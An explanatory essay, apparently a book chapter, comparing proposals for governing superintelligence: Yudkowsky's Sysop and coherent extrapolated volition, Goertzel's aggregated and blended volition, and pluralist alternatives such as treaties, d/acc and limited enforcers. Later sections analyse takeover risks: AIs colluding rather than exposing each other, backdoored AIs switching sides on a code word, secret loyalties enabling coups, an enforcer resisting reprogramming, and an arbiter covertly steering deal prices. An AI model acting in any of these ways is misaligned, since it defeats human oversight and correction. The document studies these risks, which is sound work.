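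He gave up because a substantial minority of people, including some of the most respected Extropians, kept picturing a tribal chief however often he told them not to. He didn't say that the critics had refuted him. By June 2002 he was telling Leitl that he should never have raised the subject, and that a Friendly AI need not be a singleton. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim at.

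Yudkowsky now wants to stop people from building superintelligence. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* reports a debate in which he faced Sandberg again, along with Max More and Natasha Vita-More. He proposed a global treaty banning it, under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the ban. This proposal and the Sysop scenario both respond to the fear that one bad superintelligence would be enough to destroy everyone. In 2001, he hoped that a good one would come first and prevent bad ones.

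## Acting on what humanity would want if it knew more

The Sysop would have enforced a rule that Yudkowsky chose, and if he was wrong about consent, everyone would have had to live with his mistake. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he tried to avoid making such choices for other people. He wrote that the programmers of a superintelligence were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He proposed that their machine should work out what people would want if they understood more, and act where those wishes agree. He called these shared wishes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV.

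### From a decision to a volition

Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who has to choose between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred guesses wrongly and decides to take box A, but his "volition" is to have box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

The machine would start with a model of each person's mind, perhaps based on a complete readout of the brain. It would then estimate what that person would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the person they hope to be. Knowing more would correct mistakes like Fred's. Thinking faster would let someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks see the simpler method he would have found after a week's thought.

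People might reverse a decision if they were more like the person they wish to be. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. The machine finds that Fred's real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes one day to hate nobody. Without the hatred, he would be horrified by his plan. Yudkowsky therefore left the murder out of Fred's volition.

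The machine would also estimate how people would change one another if they had "grown up farther together", because nobody develops in isolation. Yudkowsky thought it could be enough for the machine to conclude with 99 percent confidence that between 78 and 82 percent of people would agree on something, without predicting each person exactly. He acknowledged that its models of people might have to stay less accurate so that they did not become conscious.

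### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far the machine could trust an extrapolated wish, including spread and muddle. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, as when there is a 30 percent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one but complain if you didn't.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a wish at a short distance once someone explained it. A wish at a medium distance would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and one at a long distance would be incomprehensible to you. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, and his wish to spare Steve is at a medium one.

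Wishes are coherent when many people strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and few strongly disagree. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 percent. Any method of adding up wishes has to compare their strength across people, and Yudkowsky did not say how to do that.

He wanted the machine to need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it. Steering people towards one narrow possibility rules out nearly everything else, while preventing one leaves them free to choose among the rest. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can follow. He thought this was a poor reason to make people fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

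If humanity's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate, the machine should leave the problem alone, call a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

### May people create new minds?

People disagree about whether anyone should be free to create new minds, such as digital people. Yudkowsky's rules give different results for different versions of the question. The wishes in the table are invented because nobody knows what people's extrapolated wishes would be.

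| Question | Extrapolated wishes | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| May someone create a mind in order to torture it? | Nearly everyone strongly objects, and would say so today | Prevents it |
| May someone create digital people who will have good lives? | The answer depends on what kind of society people go on to choose | Leaves the choice open |
| Should people fill the galaxy with happy minds? | Distant future selves probably say yes, for reasons nobody now understands | Does not do it, but may stop anyone from making it impossible |
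| Should all creation of new minds stop? | A minority says yes, but most people want to be able to have children | Does not stop it |

A ban on creating any minds would also be a form of restraint, but it would rule out so many futures that it would need far more agreement than a ban on torture.

Leaving a choice open may require limits on what people do in the meantime. If one man makes a trillion copies of himself while everyone else is still thinking, he has made the choice for them. The machine might have to forbid copying on that scale while allowing ordinary births. The copies would not get a say at first, because Yudkowsky would start with the people who exist when the process begins.

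CEV would probably not settle the dispute over the dam. Yudkowsky said the initial process would not specify whether France or Germany gets Alsace-Lorraine, and the rest of humanity may have no strong wish about one river. The two countries would have to settle the dispute themselves, unless people's extrapolated wishes agreed on a procedure for such cases.

### A process that chooses its successor

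Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a process that runs first and determines what should replace it. The outcome might be another superintelligence, a legislature, a constitution or an orderly shutdown. He did not want to fix permanent rules, because the programmers would then have to get them right the first time.

He guessed that people might want to live under CEV for a while, with a few background rules that worked like laws of nature and that anyone could learn. CEV would give civilisation "emergency first aid" but not do people's work for them. As people grew wiser, their decisions would come closer to their volitions, until they could simply vote.

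Two days after writing the first version, he realised that he had confused a place to live with a process for choosing one. This affected his rules about agreement. If every change required a compromise, people might never get rid of the programmers' first attempt, because even abolishing compromise would require one. He therefore wanted a strong enough agreement to be able to rewrite the whole process. He also made the rules that made it harder to act than to refrain optional, so the machine might not follow the table at all.

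Some readers asked why the machine should combine people's wishes instead of granting each person's separately. Yudkowsky answered that a collective process could decide to become an individual one, but not the reverse. He also worried about infants, whose own wishes might not include growing up to be human. Christian Rovner, one of his questioners, still disliked that CEV could coerce anyone. Yudkowsky conceded that he was wrong to allow coercion if libertarianism was correct, but he was not sure that it was, and wanted to leave the question to humanity.

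### Whose minds and whose wishes

If the process starts with living humans, animals and people not yet born count only as far as living humans care about them. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an encyclopedia page that gives Yudkowsky's later account, argues that this concern could be enough to protect animals. Most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet human needs in other ways, so a small group that strongly objected might prevail.

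Yudkowsky defended including all of humanity by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who were clever enough to build a superintelligence and cautious enough to fear getting it wrong. They ask themselves how they would advise an atheistic American Jew with the same task. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would refuse. They could advise him to extrapolate his own wishes, and to include everyone else's in case his own were too corrupt. Yudkowsky thought he should follow the advice such enemies would give him.

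The argument works only on people who fear they might be wrong. It would not convince Dennis, another of Yudkowsky's characters, who thinks fairness means he should own the world. If Dennis can build the machine first, he does not need to persuade anyone.

Goertzel asked whether an extrapolated wish is still one's own. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), he rewrote the story about Fred and Steve so that Fred wants to marry Susie. The machine finds that Fred is drawn to her because she reminds him of his mother, and that a wiser Fred would find the match disgusting. Goertzel said he would be extremely wary of a machine that told him this was what he really wanted. He thought part of being Fred was finding out for himself that he didn't love Susie in the right way.

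Yudkowsky agreed that people should not treat one another like this. If a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the friend's decision should stand, because people are bad at extrapolating and too eager to run other people's lives. He thought that a superintelligence called for different precautions. It would probably not interfere with Fred's wedding in any case, since most of humanity has no strong wish about whom he marries.

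Goertzel's objection is more serious when it concerns something nearly everyone does. Yudkowsky suggested that people might one day look back on sending children to school as a crime like slavery. If everyone's extrapolated wishes agreed on this, the machine might close the schools even though parents everywhere objected. It might also not tell them why. Yudkowsky guessed that people would be worse off if CEV argued with them or showed them its reasoning.

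### The order of reflection

The result may also depend on which change the machine makes first. Suppose a devout woman wishes her faith were stronger. If the machine first makes her more the person she wishes to be, she may dismiss evidence against her faith because her faith is stronger. If it gives her the evidence first, she may lose her faith and no longer wish to strengthen it.

Yudkowsky saw part of this problem. He said the machine has to ask what you would call wisdom if you knew more and thought faster, and then ask that wiser self the next question. It can't begin by asking what you would call wisdom if you were already wiser. This suggests the woman should get the evidence first, but it leaves many other choices about order open. He would let the machine try a second order if the first produced no agreement. He accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different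 results, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live.

In the online discussion *CEV*, one participant proposed finding the wishes people already share and only then extrapolating them. It also includes the argument that agreement becomes harder the further the machine extrapolates, because people's ideals differ more than their everyday wishes.

Yudkowsky expected people to agree more if they knew more, because better knowledge would end disputes that rest on factual mistakes. He also thought that hatreds tend to cancel out while love adds up. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wanted everyone to do well. However, people who love everyone may still disagree about what is good for people. A missionary and a doctor may both love a dying man, but the missionary wants to baptise him and the doctor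 wants to let him sleep.

### Cruel wishes and the last judge

Yudkowsky worried that only 20 percent of people might turn out to be kind when the machine extrapolated their wishes. The other 80 percent would protect themselves, but they might let anyone with a computer create and torture innocent minds, none of whom would be voters. The majority might also take away the minority's vote, or make sure its members grew up selfish too.

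The table includes a ban on torture on the assumption that nearly everyone objects to it. If only a fifth of people objected, the ban might survive under the original rules, which were sensitive to strong objections. But once those rules became optional, nothing would guarantee the ban.

A cruel minority could be dangerous too, depending on how the machine combines people's wishes. Arbital suggested borrowing from Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different moral theories bargain. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that in the original version, if bargaining fails, a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator.

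Suppose that 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. The lottery then gives everyone else a 99 percent chance of heaven and a 1 percent chance of hell. If heaven is worth 1 and an empty future is worth 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to them. They would be better off with an empty future, so the 1 percent could demand everything in return for not creating hell. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough not to start from such a lottery.

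In 2004, Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into the process to protect people, because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add its own bill of rights later, but he couldn't promise it.

Yudkowsky considered a safeguard called a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The judge could stop the machine but could not ask for a different future. Yudkowsky was not sure that a finished theory would require a judge, and he thought it would be hard to set one up safely.

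He also doubted that people in the past should be able to veto the future. If Americans in 1800 could have seen the year 2000, many would have been appalled, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Something about a good future would horrify us too. A judge might therefore reject a good future because he trusted his horror, or accept a terrible one because he had learned to distrust it.

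If the judge said no, the programmers could try another way of extrapolating. Yudkowsky allowed them about three tries. With many more, they could keep going until they got the future they wanted, and so choose it for everyone.

### Goertzel's objection to humaneness

Goertzel had raised some of these difficulties in February 2004, about three months before the CEV paper. In *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, he criticised a theory he called "Humane AI", his reconstruction of Yudkowsky's earlier views. Under this theory, an AI would adopt an ethical system to the extent that people considered it good after careful thought and discussion.

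He objected that "humaneness" might not be one definite thing. Different algorithms for combining people's wishes might produce different versions of it, and someone would have to choose between them. He also thought the result would include popular delusions. Most people believe in God and think they should, so belief in God would count as humane. One could ask instead what people would want if they were wiser, but he thought this required an outside standard of wisdom.

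CEV partly answers him. It takes its standard of wisdom from people's own judgments and corrects their factual mistakes before counting their wishes. If there is no God, a machine that knows this would leave the belief out when working out what people would want. But the machine would then be deciding whether God exists on behalf of billions of believers. The result would also still depend on the algorithm, because the programmers choose how to extrapolate and combine the wishes.

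Goertzel preferred to give the machine joy, growth and choice as its starting principles. In his paper, Yudkowsky makes fun of people who propose "Four Great Moral Principles" for AI without asking what happens if they chose the wrong ones. The same question applies to Goertzel's three principles.

### Aggregated and blended volition

By 2010, Goertzel had an alternative that also began with people's wishes. He called it coherent aggregated volition, or CAV. It uses the word "volition" in the ordinary sense of what someone chooses, so Fred's volition is to kill Steve and marry Susie. The machine represents each person's goals and beliefs together as a "gobs", short for "goal and belief set". It then searches for a single gobs that scores well on four criteria:

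1. It is logically consistent.
2. It is compact, meaning that a short description can capture it.
3. It is similar, on average, to the sets that people actually hold.
4. The evidence supports its beliefs.

In their 2012 paper, Goertzel and Pitt gave the example of Bob Jones, who longs to kill all Martians but aspires to be nonviolent. Coherent extrapolated volition would leave out this desire because Bob aspires to be nonviolent. Coherent aggregated volition would leave it out because few people share it and it doesn't fit a compact, consistent account of human values.

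The programmers would still have to decide what "on average" means. Goertzel suggested a family of averages that depend on a number p. If there are n people and dᵢ is the distance between a proposed set and person i's views, the machine could choose the set that minimizes (Σdᵢᵖ / n)^(1/p).

The choice of p can decide whether a minority affects the outcome. For example, one proposal might be at a distance of 1 from 90 people and 9 from another 10, while a second is at a distance of 3 from all 100. When p is 1, the first wins with the lower score, 1.8 to 3. When p is 2, they tie. When p is 3, the second wins, 3 to about 4.2, because a high p heavily penalises a proposal that is far from even a few people.

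Goertzel called this freedom "a feature not a bug" and expected different groups to argue for different settings. He suspected that CEV would have just as many settings if anyone defined it precisely. But his complaint about humaneness then applies to CAV too. A belief that billions of people hold scores well on similarity even if it scores badly on evidence, so the weights determine whether CAV keeps it.

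He also had an experimental reason for avoiding step-by-step extrapolation. When he used a reasoning program to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs one belief at a time, the result was sometimes very different from the original, even though there was a consistent set close to it. He acknowledged that this was not exactly what CEV would do. CAV avoids the problem by looking for a nearby set directly, and it could change as people changed. He admitted that it would probably keep more of people's bad qualities. If most people had supported slavery out of self-interest, for example, CAV might have supported it too.

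Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt replaced the term with coherent blended volition (CBV) because readers kept mistaking CAV for a simple average. A blend combines the most important parts of different views into something new, and the people who hold those views must agree that it keeps enough of them.

They wanted people to do the blending themselves, with help from the internet. They doubted that extrapolated wishes would converge, or that a convergent result would mean anything to people. Their model was Adam Kahane's method of getting opponents to explore possible futures together in detail, which had helped end apartheid peacefully in South Africa. The two countries' delegations might spend a week imagining the valley in thirty years, with and without the dam, and might discover that a smaller dam would spare the graves.

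This would be easier to accept than a machine's verdict, because the people affected would have helped to make the decision. But a method that works for a small group may not work for eight billion people. Goertzel and Pitt admitted that the internet often encouraged short messages between people who already agreed. They suggested that an AI could moderate discussions and use profiles of people's beliefs to decide routine matters, with people stepping in on contentious ones. The more the AI relied on these profiles, the more it would speak for people, which Goertzel and Pitt had hoped to avoid.

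### A goal for a second machine

Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that he might scrap CEV the following year. The Arbital page still calls it the ideal goal for a superintelligence, if its builders are extremely confident they can make a machine pursue such a complicated goal. It says their first superintelligence should instead do a limited task that gets humanity out of immediate danger, and everyone could then agree to attempt CEV with the second. In his 2023 note, Yudkowsky went further and said that CEV probably wasn't something people of ordinary intelligence should try at all.

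He has also become much less hopeful about making any superintelligence safe. In 2022 he said that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem", the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its builders intend (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, spent 2025 promoting the book he wrote with Soares, talking to policymakers and drafting an international agreement on superintelligence. For 2026, it planned to hire more people and try new ways of alerting the public to the danger (MIRI, 2025).

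## The case for many powers and a limited arbiter

The Steward, the Sysop and coherent extrapolated volition would each put one machine above everyone else, at least at first. Pluralists prefer many centres of power that keep one another in check, but they have to explain how their world would handle problems that seem to need a single authority.

### Problems that a single authority could solve

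Bostrom lists four of them. The most familiar is the arms race, in which every country would gain if all stopped, but none can safely stop alone. A singleton could make them all stop at once.

A race to colonise space could go wrong in the same way. Settlers who paused to make good use of one star system would lose the next to settlers who burned everything they found as fuel. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by the economist Robin Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, the racers would burn up the resources they were competing for. Hanson is one of the best-known critics of the idea that a single machine will take over, so at least one item on the list comes from the pluralist side.

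If one country, company or person got a superintelligence first, they could use it to take most of the available resources, creating extreme inequality. The winner might become a singleton anyway. Bostrom argues that a singleton created beforehand could share the benefits more equally.

He also worries about where evolution might lead. If digital minds can copy themselves, the kinds that make the most copies will become the most common, even if they are joyless. A digital worker who never sees friends or listens to music can do more paid work and buy more computers to run its copies. A singleton could make this less profitable, for instance by taxing copies.

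Rivals have solved some problems of this kind by treaty. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, for example, they have almost stopped making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Bostrom says only that the problems he describes may be unsolvable without a singleton. His argument is strongest where a single violation could be disastrous. One secret superintelligence might conquer everyone who kept the treaty, whereas one factory secretly making refrigerants does little harm.

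### What disappears with the last rival

If a singleton went bad, the whole of civilisation would go bad with it. Bostrom points out that neighbours may overtake or invade a country with a ruinous economic system. Some of its people leave, foreign inventions reach those who stay, and reformers can point to somewhere better. In the 1980s, most East Germans could watch West German television. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, thousands of them left that way, and the Berlin Wall fell two months later. If East Germany had governed the whole world, its people would have had no foreign television to watch and no other country to go to.

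Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might protect itself by maintaining many different societies within it. A ruler that wanted to learn from its mistakes could then see which societies did well, but a bad ruler would have a strong reason to close down the ones that embarrassed it.

Tyrants also die, and their heirs often want something different. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, considers whether AI could remove this limit. Artificial general intelligence means AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. *What is lock in*, an online comparison of definitions, includes Riedel's definition, under which the values of such an AI are locked in if it is a singleton and they don't change over time.

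Finnveden and his co-authors think an institution run by such AIs could pursue the same values for millions of years, and perhaps much longer. Its memory would be digital, so it could keep exact copies of its founding values and repair any that became damaged. If it kept five copies far apart, each with a 1 percent chance of damage in a year, and restored the damaged ones from the majority once a year, it would lose the majority about once in 100,000 years. With eleven copies, this would happen about once in two billion years. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a hacker or a shared design flaw could easily damage many of them at once.

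The meaning of a text can drift even if the text survives, as when judges argue over old constitutions. The institution could store the minds of its founders, or AIs that understood them, and run them whenever a question of interpretation came up. If an official's views began to drift, it could replace that official with an earlier copy. Its soldiers and police would be machines too, so people could not bring it down by refusing to serve.

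This claim is about what is technically possible, not how likely anyone is to build such an institution. Even a writer who thinks lock-in could happen this century admits, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, that his main treatment of it was "pretty hand-wavy". But the argument does not require the institution to seize power. Several rivals could lock in a settlement by agreeing to let machines like these enforce it, so pluralists who favour treaties have to worry about lock-in too.

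### Whether one machine would get ahead

Pluralists have an easier case if no machine is likely to take over. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one would on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and again in person in June 2011. MIRI published the exchange in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" means one AI suddenly improving itself so fast that nobody can catch up.

Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were investors considering UberTool, a company whose tools are unusually good for improving one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until it can suddenly dominate most of the world's industries. He asked what evidence would persuade anyone to believe the plan would work. He compared it with the real case of Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory pioneered the computer mouse and hypertext in the 1960s, partly so that its own staff could work better. Engelbart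 had some of the most important ideas of the century, but he didn't take over the world. Hanson thought this was because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who make and use the tools.

Hanson also listed conditions that make competition lopsided, such as a design that comes in one big lump, and others that keep it more even, such as leaky information and shared standards. Our form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results. Hanson thought this was mainly because information leaked more easily by then. People who fear that everything will depend on the friendliness of one winner therefore have reason to want more leaks and shared standards.

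Yudkowsky thought an AI rewriting its own mind would be unlike any of these cases. He pointed to human intelligence, which evolution produced from an ape's brain in a few million years, with results far out of proportion to the change in design.

A small lead could matter a great deal even if ideas spread fairly quickly. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) explain that a country a few months behind might be many generations behind in technology. If AI made research a hundred times faster, a rival three months behind would lack 25 years' worth of progress at the old rate. The first five nuclear powers tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of several years can occur even when governments are rushing. However, spies in the Manhattan Project gave the Soviet Union a lot of help, and an AI might leak more suddenly than a bomb design, because someone who stole the files of a finished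 AI could run it the same day without first building a plutonium factory.

### Machines that watch one another

A world that starts with many powers can still end up with one, so pluralists need a way to keep power divided. The novelist and physicist David Brin relies on mutual accountability. In *The Transparent Society* (1998), he argued that surveillance is most dangerous when it runs one way, and that citizens should be able to watch officials as closely as officials watch them.

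Brin applied the idea to AI in a 2023 article, *Give Every AI a Soul, or Else*. People already face opponents cleverer than themselves, and when a hostile lawyer comes after them, for example, they hire a lawyer of their own. He wants each AI to have a separate, registered identity so that others can hold it responsible, and he wants AIs to be rewarded for exposing one another's misconduct.

But opposing lawyers argue in front of a judge, and if two superintelligences disagreed about whether one had cheated, people might be unable to tell which was right. The AIs might also do better by agreeing on a story than by exposing each other. Brin's scheme would work best when cheating leaves evidence that someone less clever can check.

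Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to reduce what an attacker can achieve. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he argued that people should speed up technologies for defending themselves ahead of those for attacking or controlling others. He called this "d/acc", where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or democratic. His examples include cleaner indoor air, which would slow a plague, and software that is much harder to hack. He also mentioned Switzerland, whose mountains have long helped its people govern themselves.

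If defence is strong enough, one aggressor can't destroy everyone, which weakens the repeated-draw argument for a Sysop. But the same defences could protect a tyrant from any outside attack, which is Yudkowsky's other fear. Defence may also lag far behind some weapons. Clean air might stop a germ, but it's hard to see what would protect a city from Bostrom's imaginary bomb made of metal, glass and a battery.

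### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave a reason for dispersing decisions that applies even to a ruler with perfect intentions. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that central planners can't gather the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns what he called "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which half-empty ship is about to leave port. It is scattered among millions of people and soon goes out of date. Prices let others benefit from it without having to learn it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less tin without knowing why the price rose.

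A machine that modelled every mind would have much of the information Hayek's planner lacked. It would learn about the half-empty ship as soon as the shipper did and know how badly each buyer needed tin. So his 1945 argument depends partly on limits that a powerful enough machine could overcome.

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek made the stronger claim that competition uncovers facts nobody would otherwise know. The farmers below the dam may learn only in their first dry June that another crop will grow with half the water. Until then, no farmer knows this, so the machine can't learn it by reading their minds. It might work it out from crop biology and soil chemistry, but then it's doing agricultural research, and it may have to plant something to be sure. As a post on Econlib about the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate puts it, "Observation is a better way to learn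 about the world than imagination."

Simulating trade would be difficult for another reason. The machine might predict how much June water one farmer would buy at a given price. But the price depends on what all the other farmers do, and their choices depend on the price and on what they expect from one another. If somebody invents a better pump, the price and the choices change again. To predict the price reliably, the machine would have to simulate the whole market, including its inventors.

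The arbiter would also have fewer examples of whole economies to learn from than of individual people. In a July 2024 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Shulman pointed out that a developer can train an AI on forecasts about a million workers, whose lives are largely independent of one another, but there is only one world economy to practise on. He expected AI to forecast recessions much better than economists do, but not nearly as well as it could if it had other planets to study. An arbiter might therefore be better at predicting which couples will divorce than at predicting a financial crash.

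Hayek's argument therefore still counts against letting the arbiter plan the economy. It is weaker against an arbiter that acts only as a judge, because a judge doesn't need to know future prices to decide a murder case. A sensible arbiter could also let people trade freely while learning from what they do. Hayek's argument would then be a reason for the arbiter to leave people alone most of the time, but not a reason to deny it the power to interfere.

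### An arbiter that only enforces agreements

A more limited arbiter would enforce people's agreements but let them set the terms. This fits Hayek's argument, because people can change the terms as they learn more. It also offers an answer to Bostrom's list, since rivals could agree to stop an arms race if each were sure the others would too.

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, gave a reason to expect that rivals will want such agreements in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*. He argued that advanced AI could create so much wealth that nearly everyone would do better by sharing it than by fighting over it. The title refers to Pareto improvements, the economic term for changes that benefit someone and harm nobody.

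Suppose two powers have 50 units of resources each, and AI will raise the total from 100 to 10,000. Each power gets the same satisfaction from every doubling of its resources. If they share equally, each gets 5,000, which is about 6.6 doublings. If one of them fights for everything and wins, it gets one more doubling. If it loses, it keeps one unit, about 5.6 halvings below where it started. Fighting therefore makes sense only if a power is at least 92 percent sure of winning.

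But if the total stayed at 100, the power would still need to be about 85 percent sure, so most of its caution comes from how terrible losing would be. A government that cares more about its share of the total than about wealth may not be cautious at all.

Even rivals who want an agreement have to trust one another to keep it. Suppose the upstream government in the dam dispute owns the river. If it holds the June water back, it can generate extra electricity worth 10 million a year. The same water is worth 16 million to the farmers. If they pay 13 million for it, each side is 3 million better off than with no deal.

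| What happens | The government gets (millions) | The farmers get (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| There is no deal, and the government holds the water back | 10 | 0 |
| Both sides keep the deal | 13 | 3 |
| The farmers pay first, and the government holds the water back anyway | 23 | −13 |
| The government releases the water first, and the farmers don't pay | 0 | 16 |

Whichever side acts second can gain by cheating, so neither wants to go first, and they may end up with no deal. An enforcer could solve this by holding the farmers' 13 million and paying it out when the water crosses the border. It would need only a gauge in the river to do this, and wouldn't have to know which minister is bluffing or why the farmers want the water.

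In a dry year, the gauge reads low, and the government says it released all the water it had. If the enforcer gives the money back to the farmers, the government loses both the payment and the electricity through no fault of its own. So the two sides add a clause: the government gets paid if it did its best. The enforcer now has to check the rainfall, the reservoir and the engineers' logs, and decide what "its best" means. If the engineers might fake the logs, the enforcer has a reason to read their private messages.

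This extra information can hurt the side that provides it. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology doesn't always make arms control easier, because states need transparency but can also be harmed by it. A plan of the dam's control room would help an inspector, but also anyone who wanted to bomb the dam. A human inspector can't erase his memory of the room, but a machine could examine it, report only whether the government kept its promise, and delete everything else.

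The enforcer could also gain power by suggesting prices. Any payment between 10 and 16 million leaves both sides better off, and if they can't agree on one, they may ask the machine for a suggestion. If it can model the farmers, it could work out that they would pay almost 16 million. It could then suggest 15.9 million, which would give nearly all the gain to the government. If it did this in thousands of disputes, it would be deciding who gets rich, even though every deal was voluntary and nobody had asked it to make that decision.

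An enforcer that suggests nothing still takes existing ownership for granted. The fields get the water whoever owns the river, because the water is worth 16 million to the farmers and the government would offer at most 10 million for it. But the farmers pay 13 million a year if the government owns the river, and nothing if they own it themselves. An enforcer that nobody can defy would make them go on paying even if the government had taken the river by force.

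### Treaties about AI itself

With a dam, an enforcer can also punish cheating afterwards. If the government gains 10 million by holding back the water and the enforcer catches half of all cheating, any fine above 20 million means that cheating loses money on average.

A treaty against building superintelligence can't rely on fines. Shulman and Armstrong point out that a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand any later sanctions, so the enforcer would have to find the project before it succeeded. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, but AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Shulman and Armstrong therefore expected verification to need "incredibly intrusive monitoring" of both. Verification may now be somewhat easier than they expected in 2011, because training the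 largest AI systems takes huge data centres full of specialised chips.

They also saw why countries might accept more monitoring for AI than for nuclear weapons. A country can live with a neighbour's nuclear weapons if it or its protector also has them. But an intelligence explosion anywhere would put every country at risk, from an accident or from the winner's military power. People who expected AI regulation to fail sometimes compared it to failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and Shulman (2009), in *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, had already discussed how AI differs from those weapons.

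More recent proposals describe the enforcer. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called for an international body to monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research, but acknowledged that it's hard to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work. *Article IX* of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book would put the body's auditors inside selected high-risk organisations, including some that used to do AI research. The auditors' reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. This body would face the same difficulty as the enforcer in the dry year, because someone has to judge whether a mathematician's project is really about AI.

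Shulman and Armstrong also suggested that early AI systems could do the enforcing. If these systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers could use them to impose safety rules on everyone and slow the next steps in AI development. That might prevent a disaster, but the losers of the race would live under rules they never accepted. The arrangement would therefore resemble Goertzel's Steward more than a treaty between equals.

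### Whose machine it is

Two rivals can share an enforcer only if neither suspects that it secretly works for the other. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman said that such trust would currently be very hard to establish. Russia or China can't reliably find every weakness in a program as large as Windows. An AI may also behave well for years and then change sides on hearing a secret code word. Seeing the source code and a full history of its development would help but might not be enough.

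Once everyone understands AI well, each side could train its own adviser and trust that. Before then, trust is harder to establish if one side is far ahead and won't hand over the model that gives it its advantage. Shulman thought the weaker side might still learn something by having its own model cross-examine the stronger side's model. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, and strict rules could make lying harder, for example by requiring the stronger side to announce its hypotheses before an experiment and film the whole experiment. Researchers could test the rules in advance by rewarding a strong model for lying successfully under them.

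Cross-examination probably works better for showing that something exists than for showing that it doesn't. A weak chess player can check a winning sequence she could never have found, but it would be much harder for her to check that no winning sequence exists, because she would have to rule out every possibility. The two rivals most need to check that a model has no secret code word, which is hard for the same reason.

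Shulman also wanted a large supermajority, representing many factions, to approve the motives of any AI that could enforce its will. Such an AI should refuse illegal orders and resist illegal attempts to reprogram it. Otherwise, a president whose orders it refused could have his engineers reprogram it. But if nobody can overthrow the AI, it has the first of the two powers in Bostrom's definition of a singleton, even if it decides very little. If it wrongly concluded that an attempt to correct it was illegal, the countries that signed the treaty might be unable to stop it.

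Buterin has suggested an enforcer with a power that nobody can aim at a single victim. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he described AI hardware that would stop working unless it received signatures from three international bodies every week. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not switch off one country's hardware and leave another's running. He intended this as a way to cut the world's computing power sharply for a year or two in an emergency. The scheme would not help in a dispute like the one over the dam, where the enforcer has to act against one side. And since the hardware needs all three signatures, any one of the bodies could threaten the whole world by refusing to sign.

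Other recent work concentrates on the people who might control such machines. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, warns that leaders could make AI soldiers and officials personally loyal to them, that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems, and that a small group could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. Coups have always needed many people, who could refuse to take part. An international enforcer with its own robots would remove this protection from every country at once.

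Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects AI to bring both better tools for cooperation and the danger of AI takeover. The tools don't all have to belong to one machine. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that very advanced AI could take the form of many separate services. One system could advise the farmers, another the government, and a third could read the gauge, while a human court decided whether the government had done its best. The system reading the gauge would have little chance to become an arbiter, though the court would probably be slower than a superintelligent arbiter and might understand the evidence less well.

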